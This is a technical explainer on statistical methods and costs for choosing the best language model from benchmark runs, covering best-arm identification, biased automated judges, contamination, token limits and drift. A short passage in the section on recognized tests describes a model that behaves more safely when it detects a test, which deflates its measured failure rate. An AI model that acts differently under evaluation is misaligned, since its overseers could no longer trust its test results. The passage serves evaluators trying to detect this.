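where T is the number of evaluations, m the number of candidates and H₁ the sum of inverse squared gaps. The easiest of the six test problems is AlpacaEval, with 154 models and 805 instructions, for which H₁ is 966. The bound falls to 5 percent only at about 375,000 evaluations, three times as many as running every model on every instruction, which would give the exact answer.

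The savings also depend on having many weak candidates to drop. The six problems had between 103 and 205 candidates each. With five models, running the top two on every question takes 40 percent of a full evaluation even if the other three are never run, so a team with five close candidates shouldn't expect to save 90 percent.

### Predicting the missing scores

Zhou and colleagues' second method, UCB-E-LRF, predicts a model's scores on questions it hasn't answered. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Models that agree on past questions tend to agree on new ones, so a few numbers per model and a few per question can describe most of the table. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank. In the simplest case, with one number for each row and one for each column, 958 suitably placed scores would determine all 123,970 entries for AlpacaEval. UCB-E-LRF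 fits several such descriptions to random parts of the data and runs the questions on which their predictions differ most. Zhou and colleagues found that UCB-E-LRF did best when the leading candidates were close, while plain UCB-E did best on easier selection problems.

Real tables are only approximately low-rank, so the predictions can be systematically too high for one model and too low for another. PULSE, from Tolochinsky and colleagues, corrects for this bias.

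1. From the scores of older models, PULSE fits a short list of numbers to every question and then keeps those lists fixed.
2. It runs each new model on 64 random questions and fits a list of the same length to the model. Multiplying the model's list by a question's list, term by term, and adding up the products gives the predicted log odds of a correct answer.
3. It picks the model with the highest upper confidence limit and runs it on 64 more questions, drawn at random from those the model hasn't answered.
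4. It estimates the model's benchmark score from the known scores, the predictions for the remaining questions, and a correction for how far the predictions missed on the new 64. It averages these estimates over all the rounds in which it picked that model.
5. It returns to the third step, refits the models' lists from time to time, and names the model with the highest estimate when the budget runs out.

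The correction in the fourth step keeps errors in the predictions from biasing the estimate. Suppose a model has answered 200 of 1,000 questions, got 140 right, and is predicted to get 600 of the other 800 right. Without the correction, its estimated score is 74 percent. The program then runs the model on 80 of the 800 questions, chosen at random. The model was predicted to get 60 of these right but gets only 52. A shortfall of 8 in 80 suggests a shortfall of 80 in 800, so the corrected estimate is (140 + 600 − 80)/1,000, or 66 percent. Because the 80 questions are a random sample, the correction is right on average however bad the predictions are.

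Bad predictions can still make the estimate noisier, so PULSE multiplies them by a weight between 0 and 1. It sets this weight from earlier rounds, moving it towards 0 when the predictions are uninformative. If new models behave unlike the older ones, the predictions save far fewer runs, but the estimate stays unbiased.

PULSE's saving of up to 46 percent over UCB-E comes from tests on about 2,200 models, using MMLU-Pro and a combination of five other benchmarks. A version that used the same predictions without the correction did worse at every budget than both PULSE and UCB-E, which uses no predictions. The proven success probability is for finding the best model on the fixed benchmark. The guarantee also requires the width of the confidence limits to stay below a value that depends on the unknown gaps, as in UCB-E's theorem.

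PULSE works with a fixed budget and has no rule for stopping early. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' results to build a confidence sequence for one new model's score on a fixed set of questions. A team could check the confidence interval after every answer and stop once it was narrow enough.

### Saving labels instead of runs

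When people have to grade the answers, a team can run every model on every question and grade only some of the answers. Suppose the team is comparing two models on questions with a single right answer. If the models give the same answer, they get the same score, so nobody needs to grade it. Suppose also that the models have accuracies of 80 and 78 percent on a pool of 1,000 questions, and that exactly one of them is right on 100 of those questions. Then both are right on 740 and both are wrong on 160. The team needs to grade the 100, plus any of the 160 on which the models give different wrong answers. It can therefore find out for certain which model is better on the pool by grading at most 260 questions.

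Select-LLM, the method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extends this idea to many models and to free text, where answers are rarely identical. It first gives every model the same probability of being the best. It then picks the query on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar answers, obtains a reference answer, raises the probability of the models whose answers are closest to it, and repeats. A setting controls how much each reference answer changes the probabilities. Select-LLM tunes this setting without any reference answers, using each model's similarity to the other models as a rough substitute for its score.

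Select-LLM also needed up to 84.8 percent fewer labels to find a model close to the best. It saves no runs, because it compares the models' answers to every query before choosing which queries to label. In the experiments, the best model was the one with the highest average score on a pool of between 200 and 1,000 queries. With pools that small, models with similar scores can easily swap ranks on a new pool.

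### Which target a guarantee covers

Some methods guarantee something other than a low chance of a wrong pick. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, try to balance the quality of the chosen model against the cost of testing. For each model, their program, GittinsEval, calculates how good an alternative would have to be for further testing of that model not to be worth its cost. It tests the model with the highest figure, and stops once that model has been fully tested.

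GittinsEval often chose a model with almost the top benchmark score after 1 to 2 percent of the cost of a full evaluation. On tests with 1,500 candidates, it did better than UCB-E and SySRs at small budgets. But many of the top candidates in such a large field are almost equal, so a score very close to the top doesn't mean that GittinsEval found the best model. The best-performing version also started with a rough estimate of each benchmark's difficulty, taken from the full results. A team testing new models would have to get that estimate from elsewhere.

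Xie and colleagues prove that their rule gives the best expected balance of quality and cost if scores are normally distributed, the models are independent, and the program has to finish testing a model before choosing it. They say this does not guarantee that the rule will identify the best model on real data. They also distinguish a model's mean over the underlying distribution of questions from its average over the benchmark, and use the benchmark average in their experiments because nobody can observe the underlying mean.

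| Method | Quantity it compares | What the theory promises |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-confidence procedure on fresh random tasks | Mean score over the task distribution | A wrong pick with probability at most δ |
| UCB-E on a benchmark | Average over the benchmark's questions | An error bound too loose to apply to the six test problems |
| PULSE | Average over the benchmark's questions | Unbiased estimates, and an error bound that depends on the gaps |
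| Hsu and Shekhar's confidence sequence | One model's score on a fixed set of questions | An interval that stays valid however often the team looks |
| Select-LLM | Average over the pool of queries | Each label chosen to be roughly the most informative |
| GittinsEval | Average over the benchmark's questions | The best expected balance of quality and cost, under a simplified model |

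## Scores that differ from behaviour in deployment

The guarantees so far apply to a model's recorded mean score on the test. A team choosing a model to deploy wants to know the mean score each model would earn on users' tasks if the scorer made no mistakes. When these two scores differ, extra runs make the estimate of the test score more precise but do not reduce the difference.

### How far bias can move the winner

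Suppose every model's test mean lies within b of its deployment mean, and the team finds the model with the highest test mean. In deployment, that model may score b lower than it did on the test, while a rival that was just behind it scores b higher. The chosen model's deployment mean is therefore at most 2b below the best model's.

If b is 3 points and the running example's means are test means, A scores 0.70 on the test and B scores 0.65. Their deployment means could equal their test means, or they could be 0.67 and 0.68, which would make B the better choice. Both possibilities produce the same distribution of test scores, so the evidence per run is zero and no number of runs can tell them apart. A is still better than C in deployment, because its test lead is 10 points and the two biases together can't exceed 6.

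If the team has a tolerance of ε on the test, its guaranteed tolerance in deployment is ε + 2b. With 8,765 runs, equal sampling gives a tolerance of 5 points on the test and therefore 11 points in deployment. With 25 times as many runs, about 219,000, the tolerance falls to 1 point on the test but only to 7 points in deployment.

A team can be sure that the winner is best in deployment only if its test lead exceeds 2b. Even a model that is 8 points better in deployment may lead by only 2 points on the test, in which case the team would choose the right model but couldn't show that it was the best.

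*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) formally analyses arms whose true values remain uncertain within a known range even after infinitely many samples. It concludes that arms whose ranges overlap can't be separated. It also finds that standard best-arm algorithms are fairly robust in this setting, as long as they aim for the best choice the uncertainty allows.

Bias can change the ranking only if it differs between models. If every model scores 10 points lower on the test than in deployment, the order stays the same. The full 2b applies when the test overstates one model's performance by b and understates another's by b.

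### Automated judges

Many teams use a language model to grade answers because it costs far less than a person. Such a judge may give higher scores to long or confident answers whether or not they are right. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve kinds of bias and found that even strong ones were biased. On its susceptibility measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.2 overall and o4-mini 12.3, but o4-mini scored 30.5 for bias related to answer length.

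Those models are now old. A few months later, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for long answers in cheap judges and none in frontier ones. It recommends testing each judge on the task at hand. The judge's verdicts alone can't reveal the bias, because a model with longer answers could keep winning either because it is better or because the judge favours longer answers. The bias can be tested with a few trusted human labels, or by showing the judge the same content presented in different ways.

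*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing a model under a biased judge as a best-arm problem. Every run gets a judge score between 0 and 1, which costs perhaps 1 cent. The team can then pay perhaps 20 cents for a human audit of the same answer. The best model is the one with the highest mean audit score.

Judge scores alone provably can't identify the best model if the judge's bias may differ between models. Suppose the judge gives each of two models a score of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Either model could still be better, because the judge may overrate one more than the other.

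| | Audit score when the judge gives 0 | Audit score when the judge gives 1 | Mean audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Worse model | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Swapping the two models changes which one is best but leaves the distribution of judge scores unchanged, so any procedure that uses only those scores is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

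### Why auditing the doubtful cases misleads

One remedy is to have people check the answers that the judge is unsure about, but those answers aren't typical, so their average score is not the model's average. For example, if a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and the team audits doubtful answers ten times as often as clear ones, the share of audited answers that are right can differ from 80%.

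| | Clear answers | Doubtful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 800 | 200 |
| Judge's score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Number right | 720 | 80 |
| Probability of an audit | 5% | 50% |
| Audits | 40 | 100 |
| Right among those audited | 36 | 40 |

Of the 140 audited answers, 76 are right, or 54 percent, although the model's true score is 80 percent. A rival whose answers always seem clear to the judge could have a true score and an audited average of 75 percent. The team would pick the rival, and further audits would make the team more confident in the mistake.

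Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each audit's result by the probability that the audit would take place. An audited clear answer then counts for 20 answers and an audited doubtful one for 2. Ao and colleagues apply the weights to the judge's errors:

estimate = average of F + average of (A/π) × (Y − F).

Here F is the judge's score, Y is the audit score, π is the probability of an audit, and A is 1 if the answer is audited and 0 otherwise. In the example, the judge's average is 0.90. The judge overrated four of the audited clear answers by 1, which counts as −80 after weighting. Among the audited doubtful answers, it underrated 40 by 0.5 and overrated 60 by 0.5, a total of −10, or −20 after weighting. The correction is −100/1,000, or −0.10, which gives the correct estimate of 0.80.

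The estimate is right on average however the team chooses its audits, as long as the team records every audit probability π and never sets one to zero. If the team never audited clear answers, it could not detect the 80 that are wrong. An accurate judge has small errors, so the estimate needs fewer audits. PULSE corrects its predictions in a similar way.

### How PP-LUCB chooses models and audits

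Ao and colleagues' procedure, PP-LUCB, applies LUCB's sampling and stopping rules to the corrected estimates, with a tolerance of zero. After receiving each answer and its judge score, PP-LUCB sets the probability of auditing that answer in proportion to the typical size of the judge's error on similar answers, with a fixed minimum. It estimates this typical error from earlier audits. When audits come back late, PP-LUCB widens the confidence intervals to allow for the missing results, so delays postpone the decision without weakening the guarantee.

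If the judge's errors have a variance of 0.25 on one kind of answer and 0.05 on another, the best rule audits the first kind √5 (about 2.2) times as often. In a simulation with these variances, the rule cut costs by 21.2 percent compared with auditing at a constant rate, but by only 7.8 percent when the program had to estimate the variances as it went.

Directing audits this way saved more in a simulation with four models scoring 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, where it cut the total cost by 48 to 50 percent. With a 10-point gap, the cost fell from 1,552 to 809 times the price of a judge call. However, the judge had the same bias for every model, so its scores alone would have ranked them correctly. In a separate test where the bias differed between models, judge scores alone never identified the best one.

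PP-LUCB also chose among three combinations of model and prompt for assigning priorities to customer support tickets. It found the best one in all 40 trials while auditing about a tenth of the runs. The task was easier than it sounds, because all three combinations were about equally accurate and the 17-point gap between the top two came from a penalty for long answers, which a program can calculate without any audit. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human ratings, the procedure picked the best of six models in only 32 percent of trials, compared with 17 percent for a random choice.

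The proven guarantee also requires far more runs than these experiments suggest. With a minimum audit probability of 10 percent, the published formula requires about a million runs of each of the two leading models to tell them apart when they differ by 10 points. After the 200 runs allowed in the ticket trials, the intervals would still be at least six times as wide as the scale from 0 to 1. The experiments must therefore have used narrower intervals or named whichever model was leading when the runs ran out.

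In November 2026 Ao and colleagues published a revision whose main text omits the 48 to 50 percent saving and the 40 correct trials. It adds a simulation with four models scoring 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, in which none of 1,000 PP-LUCB trials had stopped after 2,000 rounds. By then the average interval was 11 units wide, although scores range only from 0 to 1. The choices still improved, with the leading model falling short of the best one by an average of 6.9 points after 100 rounds and 1.3 points after 2,000.

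The revision has a more practical result for tasks where one human label can score every model's answer. Four combinations of model and prompt sorted 385 banking queries by the customer's intent, and all four agreed on 338. Sampling labels from the whole set took 222 labels on average to find a combination within 1 point of the best. Sampling only from the 47 queries where they disagreed took 28, which cut the total cost, including the cost of producing the answers, by 82 percent. The guarantee of being within 1 point of the best covers only those 385 queries.

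Another algorithm in the revision needs a list of possible probability distributions for the scores, one of which must be exactly right. When the researchers shifted some success probabilities by 2.5 points, without changing any configuration's mean, the algorithm chose wrongly in 433 of 1,000 trials. The rule for PP-LUCB is safer because it needs no such list, but its intervals are so wide that few teams could wait for it to reach a decision.

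All these methods treat human audits as correct. If the auditors also favour long answers, the correction replaces the judge's bias with theirs. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can be noisy and have systematic preferences. If auditor bias can be as large as b, the 2b limit applies again, however many audits the team collects.

### When users and attackers differ from the test

An audit that finds where a judge misread answers to test prompts can't show how the model would have answered different prompts. A model's mean score also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose model A completes 80 percent of short tasks and 60 percent of long ones, while model B completes 62 percent of short tasks and 68 percent of long ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, A scores 70 percent and B scores 65 percent. But if more than about 69 percent of users' tasks are long, B will complete more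 of them overall.

A team that knows the real mix of tasks can reweight the scores to match it. If 90 percent of users' tasks are long, a reweighted test with equal numbers of long and short tasks needs about 1.6 times as many runs as a test with the right mix to reach the same precision. Reweighting doesn't help with kinds of task that the test left out. On those tasks, either model could lead by as much as 100 points. A 5-point lead on the tested kinds is therefore certain to hold overall only if untested kinds make up less than 4.8 percent of users' tasks, or about one in 21.

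Users may also explain their tasks less fully than the people who write tests. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks for which specialist models had been published. They varied the agent's underlying model, its time limit, two other settings and how much the prompt explained, from the task alone to full instructions for using the specialist model.

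For the three tasks where the specialist model was the stronger tool, the amount of information in the prompt mattered more than which of three sizes of Qwen3.5 ran the agent. When the task was to estimate galaxies' distances from images, changing the information moved the average score by 1.45 times the standard deviation between repeated runs, while changing the model moved it by 0.17 times. Information and model size also had the strongest interaction of any two settings, so the gap between two models depends on how much the prompt explains. A test with detailed prompts may therefore rank models incorrectly for users who write short ones.

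Attackers make the mismatch worse because they choose prompts that do damage. For example, one model might fail on 1 percent of attempts whatever the prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. A test with random prompts would correctly give failure rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. But an attacker who wants 10,000 harmful answers would need about a million attempts against the first model and only about 11,000 against the second, because the attacker can reuse a bad prompt after finding it. The average failure rate is therefore the wrong measure of this threat. A team can instead count a whole attack campaign as one run, as in Kaur's red-teaming example, but attackers may change their methods after the model's release.

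### Recognized tests, leaked questions and later updates

If a model behaves more carefully when it recognizes a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the time in ordinary use, recognizes 90 percent of test prompts, and never fails on those. Its measured failure rate is 0.1 percent. A rival that behaves the same everywhere and fails 0.3 percent of the time would look three times as dangerous, although it is safer. Human auditors would not find the problem by checking the scores, because every test answer would be scored correctly. To detect the difference, the team has to compare test results with monitored results from ordinary use, or make the test prompts hard to distinguish from real ones.

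Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, raises capability scores in the same way. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model answers them all correctly, its score rises from μ to μ + c(1 − μ). Model B, with a true mean of 0.65, would overtake A's 0.70 if B had seen a little over 14 percent of the questions and A had seen none. With 20 percent leaked, B would score 0.72.

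Newly written questions avoid contamination if the team keeps them private. The team can also use them to detect it, because a contaminated model's score should fall further than its rivals' between the public questions and the new ones. If the new questions are harder by the same amount for every model, the added difficulty doesn't affect this comparison. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the change in one model's score has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the team can detect a 7-point advantage from contamination but not a 1-point one.

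Even a perfect test describes the model only as it was when it was tested. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) presents certificates that bound the error rate of a judge monitoring another model's answers. The paper states that these certificates hold only while the monitored model's weights, its method of choosing words, its system prompt and the distribution of users' prompts stay the same. If a change alters that distribution, the team must recalculate the certificate. This condition is an assumption in a theorem, so it gives no estimate of how much services change in practice.

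The same condition applies to a best-arm guarantee. After an update to A, the team could check whether A's mean has fallen. Distinguishing 0.65 from a previously known 0.70 with a 5 percent error probability takes at least about 460 runs, and more if the old mean is an estimate. A rival may also have improved, which the team can find out only by running it too. If the judge's provider updates the judge, the team also needs new audits to learn the new judge's errors.

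### The token limit is part of the arm

Some mismatches come from the team's own settings. A token limit can stop an agent before it finishes a task it would have completed in deployment. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested agents on cybersecurity tasks with much larger limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allow. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

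Each time the token limit doubled, a model's success rate rose by roughly the same number of points, but newer models gained more per doubling than older ones. Which of two models scores higher can therefore depend on the limit. Suppose model X solves 40 percent of tasks at 1 million tokens and model Y solves 30 percent. If each doubling adds 3 points to X's score and 6 to Y's, Y is ahead by 16 million tokens, with 54 percent to X's 52.

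| Token limit | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 43% | 36% |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% |
| 50 million | 57% | 64% |

A best-arm test would correctly identify X as the best model at 2 million tokens and Y at 50 million. At 10 million, the test might never stop.

AISI's published results show widening gaps between models, not a reversal like this one. AISI's 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, measured the length of cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that models complete 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million, and the gap between it and older models also grew. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of individual tasks. Larger limits didn't help on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every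 model's score levelled off within its usual limit.

Wiedmann and colleagues found that raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes increased the largest model's average score on completed runs but lowered those of the two smaller models, although all three completed more runs. The longer limit may have let the smaller models carry on with a bad approach until they submitted something. The time limit mattered more than any other setting for Claude Sonnet 5, whereas information mattered most for the Qwen models. A comparison between Claude and Qwen at 5 minutes may therefore not hold at 20.

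The harness changes scores too. Asking agents to check their work had little effect, but giving them a tool that scored their answers against the reference solution raised the average on every task for both models tested. Few deployed agents would have such a tool. A team choosing an agent to deploy should test each model with the harness and limit it will have in deployment.

If the team hasn't chosen a token limit, it can treat each combination of model and limit as a separate arm. Five models at three limits make 15 arms, and for a known 5-point gap the fixed sample rises from 8,765 runs to about 33,800. The team can reduce this to about 11,300 runs, though each costs more, by running every agent only at the highest limit and recording how many tokens it had used when it succeeded. The team can then tell whether each run would have succeeded at the lower limits. This works only if the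 agent doesn't plan its work around the limit.

### Scores that settle slowly

Non-stochastic best-arm identification drops the assumption that runs are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) assumes only that each arm's score eventually settles, and the goal is to find the arm with the best final score. The method was first used to choose settings for training a model, where the error falls as training continues and the first few steps can be misleading.

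The paper analyses Successive Halving, which divides its budget equally among rounds, runs all the remaining arms equally in each round, and then drops the worse half. Let γ(t) be the furthest any arm's score can be from its final value after t runs. Two arms whose final values differ by Δ may appear in the wrong order until γ(t) falls below Δ/2. If γ(t) = 1/√t, resolving a 5-point gap (Δ = 0.05) takes 1,600 runs per arm, and the number grows with the inverse square of the gap, as it does for independent runs. If the scores settle more slowly, with γ(t) = 1/t^(1/4), the same gap takes 2.56 million runs per arm.

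Successive Halving is certain to return the best arm once the budget exceeds a threshold that depends on the rates at which scores settle and on the gaps between arms. *Hyperband* (2016) shows that a large enough budget guarantees an arm within ε/2 of the best. Successive Halving doesn't need to know the rates, and it finds the best arm sooner when scores settle faster. But a team that doesn't know the rates can't tell whether its budget has passed the threshold, so it has no equivalent of a 95 percent confidence statement.

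In the token-limit example, a team that raised the limit in stages and dropped whichever model was weaker at 2 million tokens would eliminate Y, which is better at 50 million. The theorem rules out this mistake only if the budget is large enough for both scores to be close to their final values before the first elimination.

### Means that drift during the test

Some scores keep changing because the provider changes the service or the tasks change. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) studies how to pick the best arm with a fixed budget of T runs when every arm's mean may change at any time. The changes can follow even the worst possible pattern, but they can't depend on the team's choices. The best arm is the one with the highest mean averaged over all T runs.

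Ordinary procedures can fail completely when scores change during the test. Suppose model A scores 0.60 in the first half and 0.80 in the second, while model B stays at 0.65. A's average over the whole test is 5 points higher, but an elimination procedure is likely to drop A before it improves. Choosing a model at random for each run avoids this, because every model is then equally likely to be run at every stage.

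The drawback is that the team has to keep running models that look hopeless. For K separate arms, the error probability falls like exp(−T/H), up to a constant in the exponent, where H = K/Δ² and Δ is the smallest gap. In the running example, H is 2,000. Under ordinary conditions, the comparable sum of inverse squared gaps is about 970, because D and E are easy to exclude. Drift therefore roughly doubles the difficulty here, and with five models it can't increase the difficulty by more than a factor of 2.5.

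Maynard-Zhang and colleagues' own contribution concerns arms that share features, such as combinations of a model, a prompt and a token limit. If the mean score is a weighted sum of those features, only certain neighbouring pairs of arms can be the top two. A design that focuses on distinguishing the arms within those pairs can need far fewer runs than K/Δ² when there are many similar arms.

The guarantee for the equal fixed sample described earlier also holds under drift, because Hoeffding's inequality requires scores to be independent but not identically distributed. The team runs all five models at each of 1,753 moments spread over the period, and the assumed 5-point gap becomes the best model's average lead across those moments. The team can't stop early, because the models' order may change during the rest of the period.

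The result covers only the test period, so to apply it to deployment, the team has to assume a limit on future drift. If no model's mean moves by more than 1 point a month, b grows by 1 point a month. The gap between two models can then shrink by up to 2 points a month, so a 6-point lead is safe for three months.

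## What evaluation budgets can buy

The budget for an evaluation is the number of runs, given above, multiplied by the cost of one run. Published costs range from a few cents to several hundred dollars per run. With five models and a 5-point gap, finding the best one therefore costs at least $400 at the lowest of these costs and more than $2 million at the highest.

### What one run costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or an average of $1.84 each. Running one agent through a whole benchmark cost $13 on average for ScienceAgentBench and over $450 for Online Mind2Web, which tests web navigation. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected that to cost about $20,000.

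Longer tasks cost far more. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents up to 12 hours to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. They estimate that each attempt costs $400 to run and $66 to grade automatically, or $466 per paper and $9,320 for all 20 papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, puts the total at about $9,500.

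Evaluations from 2026 cover nearly the same range. *CFAgentBench* (2026) sets tasks in construction finance, and *PiSAs* (2026) tests whether agents keep users' information private. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had agents measure a material's thermal properties through simulated experiments. In *Video2World* (2026), coding agents turned videos into interactive simulations. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked for computer-checked proofs of advanced theorems and allowed up to $200 per run. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents three hours per task to repair scientific software, play games or rebuild programs.

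| Evaluation | Average cost per run |
|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench* | $0.06 to $0.29, depending on the Claude model |
| *PiSAs*, single-agent version | $0.08 |
| Weston and colleagues | $1.66 for Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | $1.84 |
| *Video2World* | $4.85 |
| Arnal and colleagues | $41 |
| Li and colleagues | $48, but $397 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Starace and colleagues | $466 |

Waiting for prices to fall helps only a team that can accept older levels of capability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and produced longer reasoning.

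Harder tasks also cost more to run. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. PaperBench's grader used about 52 million tokens, which cost $66. At that rate, a run of a billion tokens would cost about $1,270.

A team can save money by stopping runs earlier, but this changes what the runs test. Li and colleagues limited each run to three hours because of cost. In their tests, 42 percent of successes came after the first hour, and a one-hour limit would have moved the model Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, the leading agent also changes with the spending limit per run.

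### The price of finding the best of five

The table shows the cost of finding the best model in the hardest arrangement of the five-model example, where four tied models trail the leader and all scores are near 50 percent. It uses four of the costs above and a 5 percent error probability. The minimum is the lower bound for every reliable procedure, and Track-and-Stop is the version with the proved threshold.

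| | Runs | At $0.084 | At $1.84 | At $41 | At $466 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point gap, minimum | 4,770 | $400 | $8,800 | $195,000 | $2.2 million |
| 5-point gap, Track-and-Stop | 27,500 | $2,300 | $51,000 | $1.1 million | $12.8 million |
| 2-point gap, minimum | 29,800 | $2,500 | $55,000 | $1.2 million | $13.9 million |
| 2-point gap, Track-and-Stop | 194,000 | $16,000 | $357,000 | $7.9 million | $90 million |

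If the rivals are spread out, as in the original example with means from 0.70 down to 0.50, the minimum is 2,080 runs. These would cost $3,800 at the leaderboard's average cost per run and $970,000 at PaperBench's.

The figures in the last column are too high for PaperBench, because its grader gives partial marks. A variance of 1/4 is right for 0-or-1 scores near 50 percent, but partial marks usually vary less. If they had a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance would be 0.04, and the minimum for a 5-point gap would fall to about 760 runs, or $356,000. Partial marks are therefore useful when runs are expensive, provided that they measure something the team cares about, since a half-finished repair, for example, may be worthless to a user.

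### The smallest gap a budget can resolve

Most teams have a fixed amount to spend, so they need the calculation in reverse. With K models, tied rivals and a variance of 1/4, the smallest gap that N runs in total can resolve at a 5 percent error probability is

Δ = (1 + √(K − 1)) × √(1.325/N).

Kapoor and colleagues' 21,730 runs come to about 2,400 per benchmark, shared among nine models. With that many runs, the formula puts the smallest lead that can be reliably detected at 9.0 points if the runs are divided ideally, with more for the leader, and 9.9 points if every model gets the same number. A benchmark of this size therefore can't reliably identify the best of nine models when the lead is 5 points, even if every run uses a fresh, independent task.

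Both figures depend on the assumption that all eight rivals are equally close to the leader. If seven of them were so far behind that they needed almost no runs, the limit would fall to 4.7 points. It would also fall if the models scored far from 50 percent. At scores near 90 percent, the variance is about 0.09, which lowers the limit from 9.0 points to 5.4.

For five models, with tied rivals near 50 percent, the smallest gaps in points are:

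| Budget | At $0.084 a run | At $1.84 | At $41 | At $466 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 22 | about 70 |
| $100,000 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 24 |
| $1 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 |

Spending ten times as much shrinks the smallest detectable gap by a factor of about three, because the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Procedures used in practice do somewhat worse than the table shows. Elimination by betting needs about 2.6 times the minimum number of runs at a 5-point gap, so on the same budget the smallest gap it can detect is about 1.6 times as wide.

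### Short prompts

Money is rarely the obstacle for tests that cost a few cents per run. At the PiSAs price, separating five models that are 1 point apart costs at least $10,000. Telling a model that fails 0.1 percent of the time from one that fails 0.2 percent takes about 58,000 runs with the betting method, or $4,900. These runs include an agent's work and a panel of automated judges, so a single question and answer normally costs less.

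Current safety suites are much smaller than these budgets would allow. The largest suite in the earlier table has 2,100 prompts, and running all of them on five models would cost about $880 at the same price. The main constraint is the supply of distinct prompts that resemble real use, because repeating old ones adds little.

Money becomes the limit again when failures are very rare. Distinguishing a model that fails once in 100,000 runs from one that fails twice takes at least 3.1 million runs, or $260,000.

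### Agent tasks

Agent evaluations usually give each model between 50 and 500 runs. With n runs per model, the smallest gap is √(2.65/n), regardless of how many rivals are tied. The table applies this formula to five benchmarks. The figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). For benchmarks that repeat tasks, the last column assumes a correlation of 0.74 between attempts at the same task, the value estimated earlier for the coding model Devstral-2.

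| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | Smallest gap if all runs were independent | Smallest gap allowing for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS 2 | 48 | 1 | 23 points | 23 points |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 | 1 | 19 points | 19 points |
| CFAgentBench | 40 | 5 | 12 points | 23 points |
| AutoformBench | 341 | 1 | 9 points | 9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5 | 8 points | 15 points |

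Comparing models on the same tasks improves on this. If each pair of models disagrees on 15 percent of tasks, the gaps in the table shrink by about 45 percent.

Whether a benchmark is large enough depends on how far ahead the best model is. On AutoformBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of 341 theorems, including 66 that every other model missed, and missed only one that another model solved. It led by at least 19 percentage points, and when it and another model got different results, Astra was nearly always the one that solved the theorem. With nine models, the betting method would have needed about 90 theorems, in random order, to identify Astra as the best. At the average cost per theorem, that would have come to about $33,000, roughly a quarter of the $125,606 spent on the full evaluation.

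Li and colleagues' result was much closer. Astra nearly or fully completed 37 of the 77 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 32, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. If the two models' outcomes differ on a fifth of tasks, confirming a gap of that size takes at least 250 tasks. The Astra runs alone would cost about $98,000.

The survey of evaluation costs recommends repeating every run eight times for a "statistically credible" result, which would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Repeats are needed to measure reliability. The survey cites an agent whose success rate fell from 60 percent on one attempt to 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeats help less in finding the model with the highest mean score. If attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.74, the extra $280,000 would narrow the margin of error by only about 12 percent.

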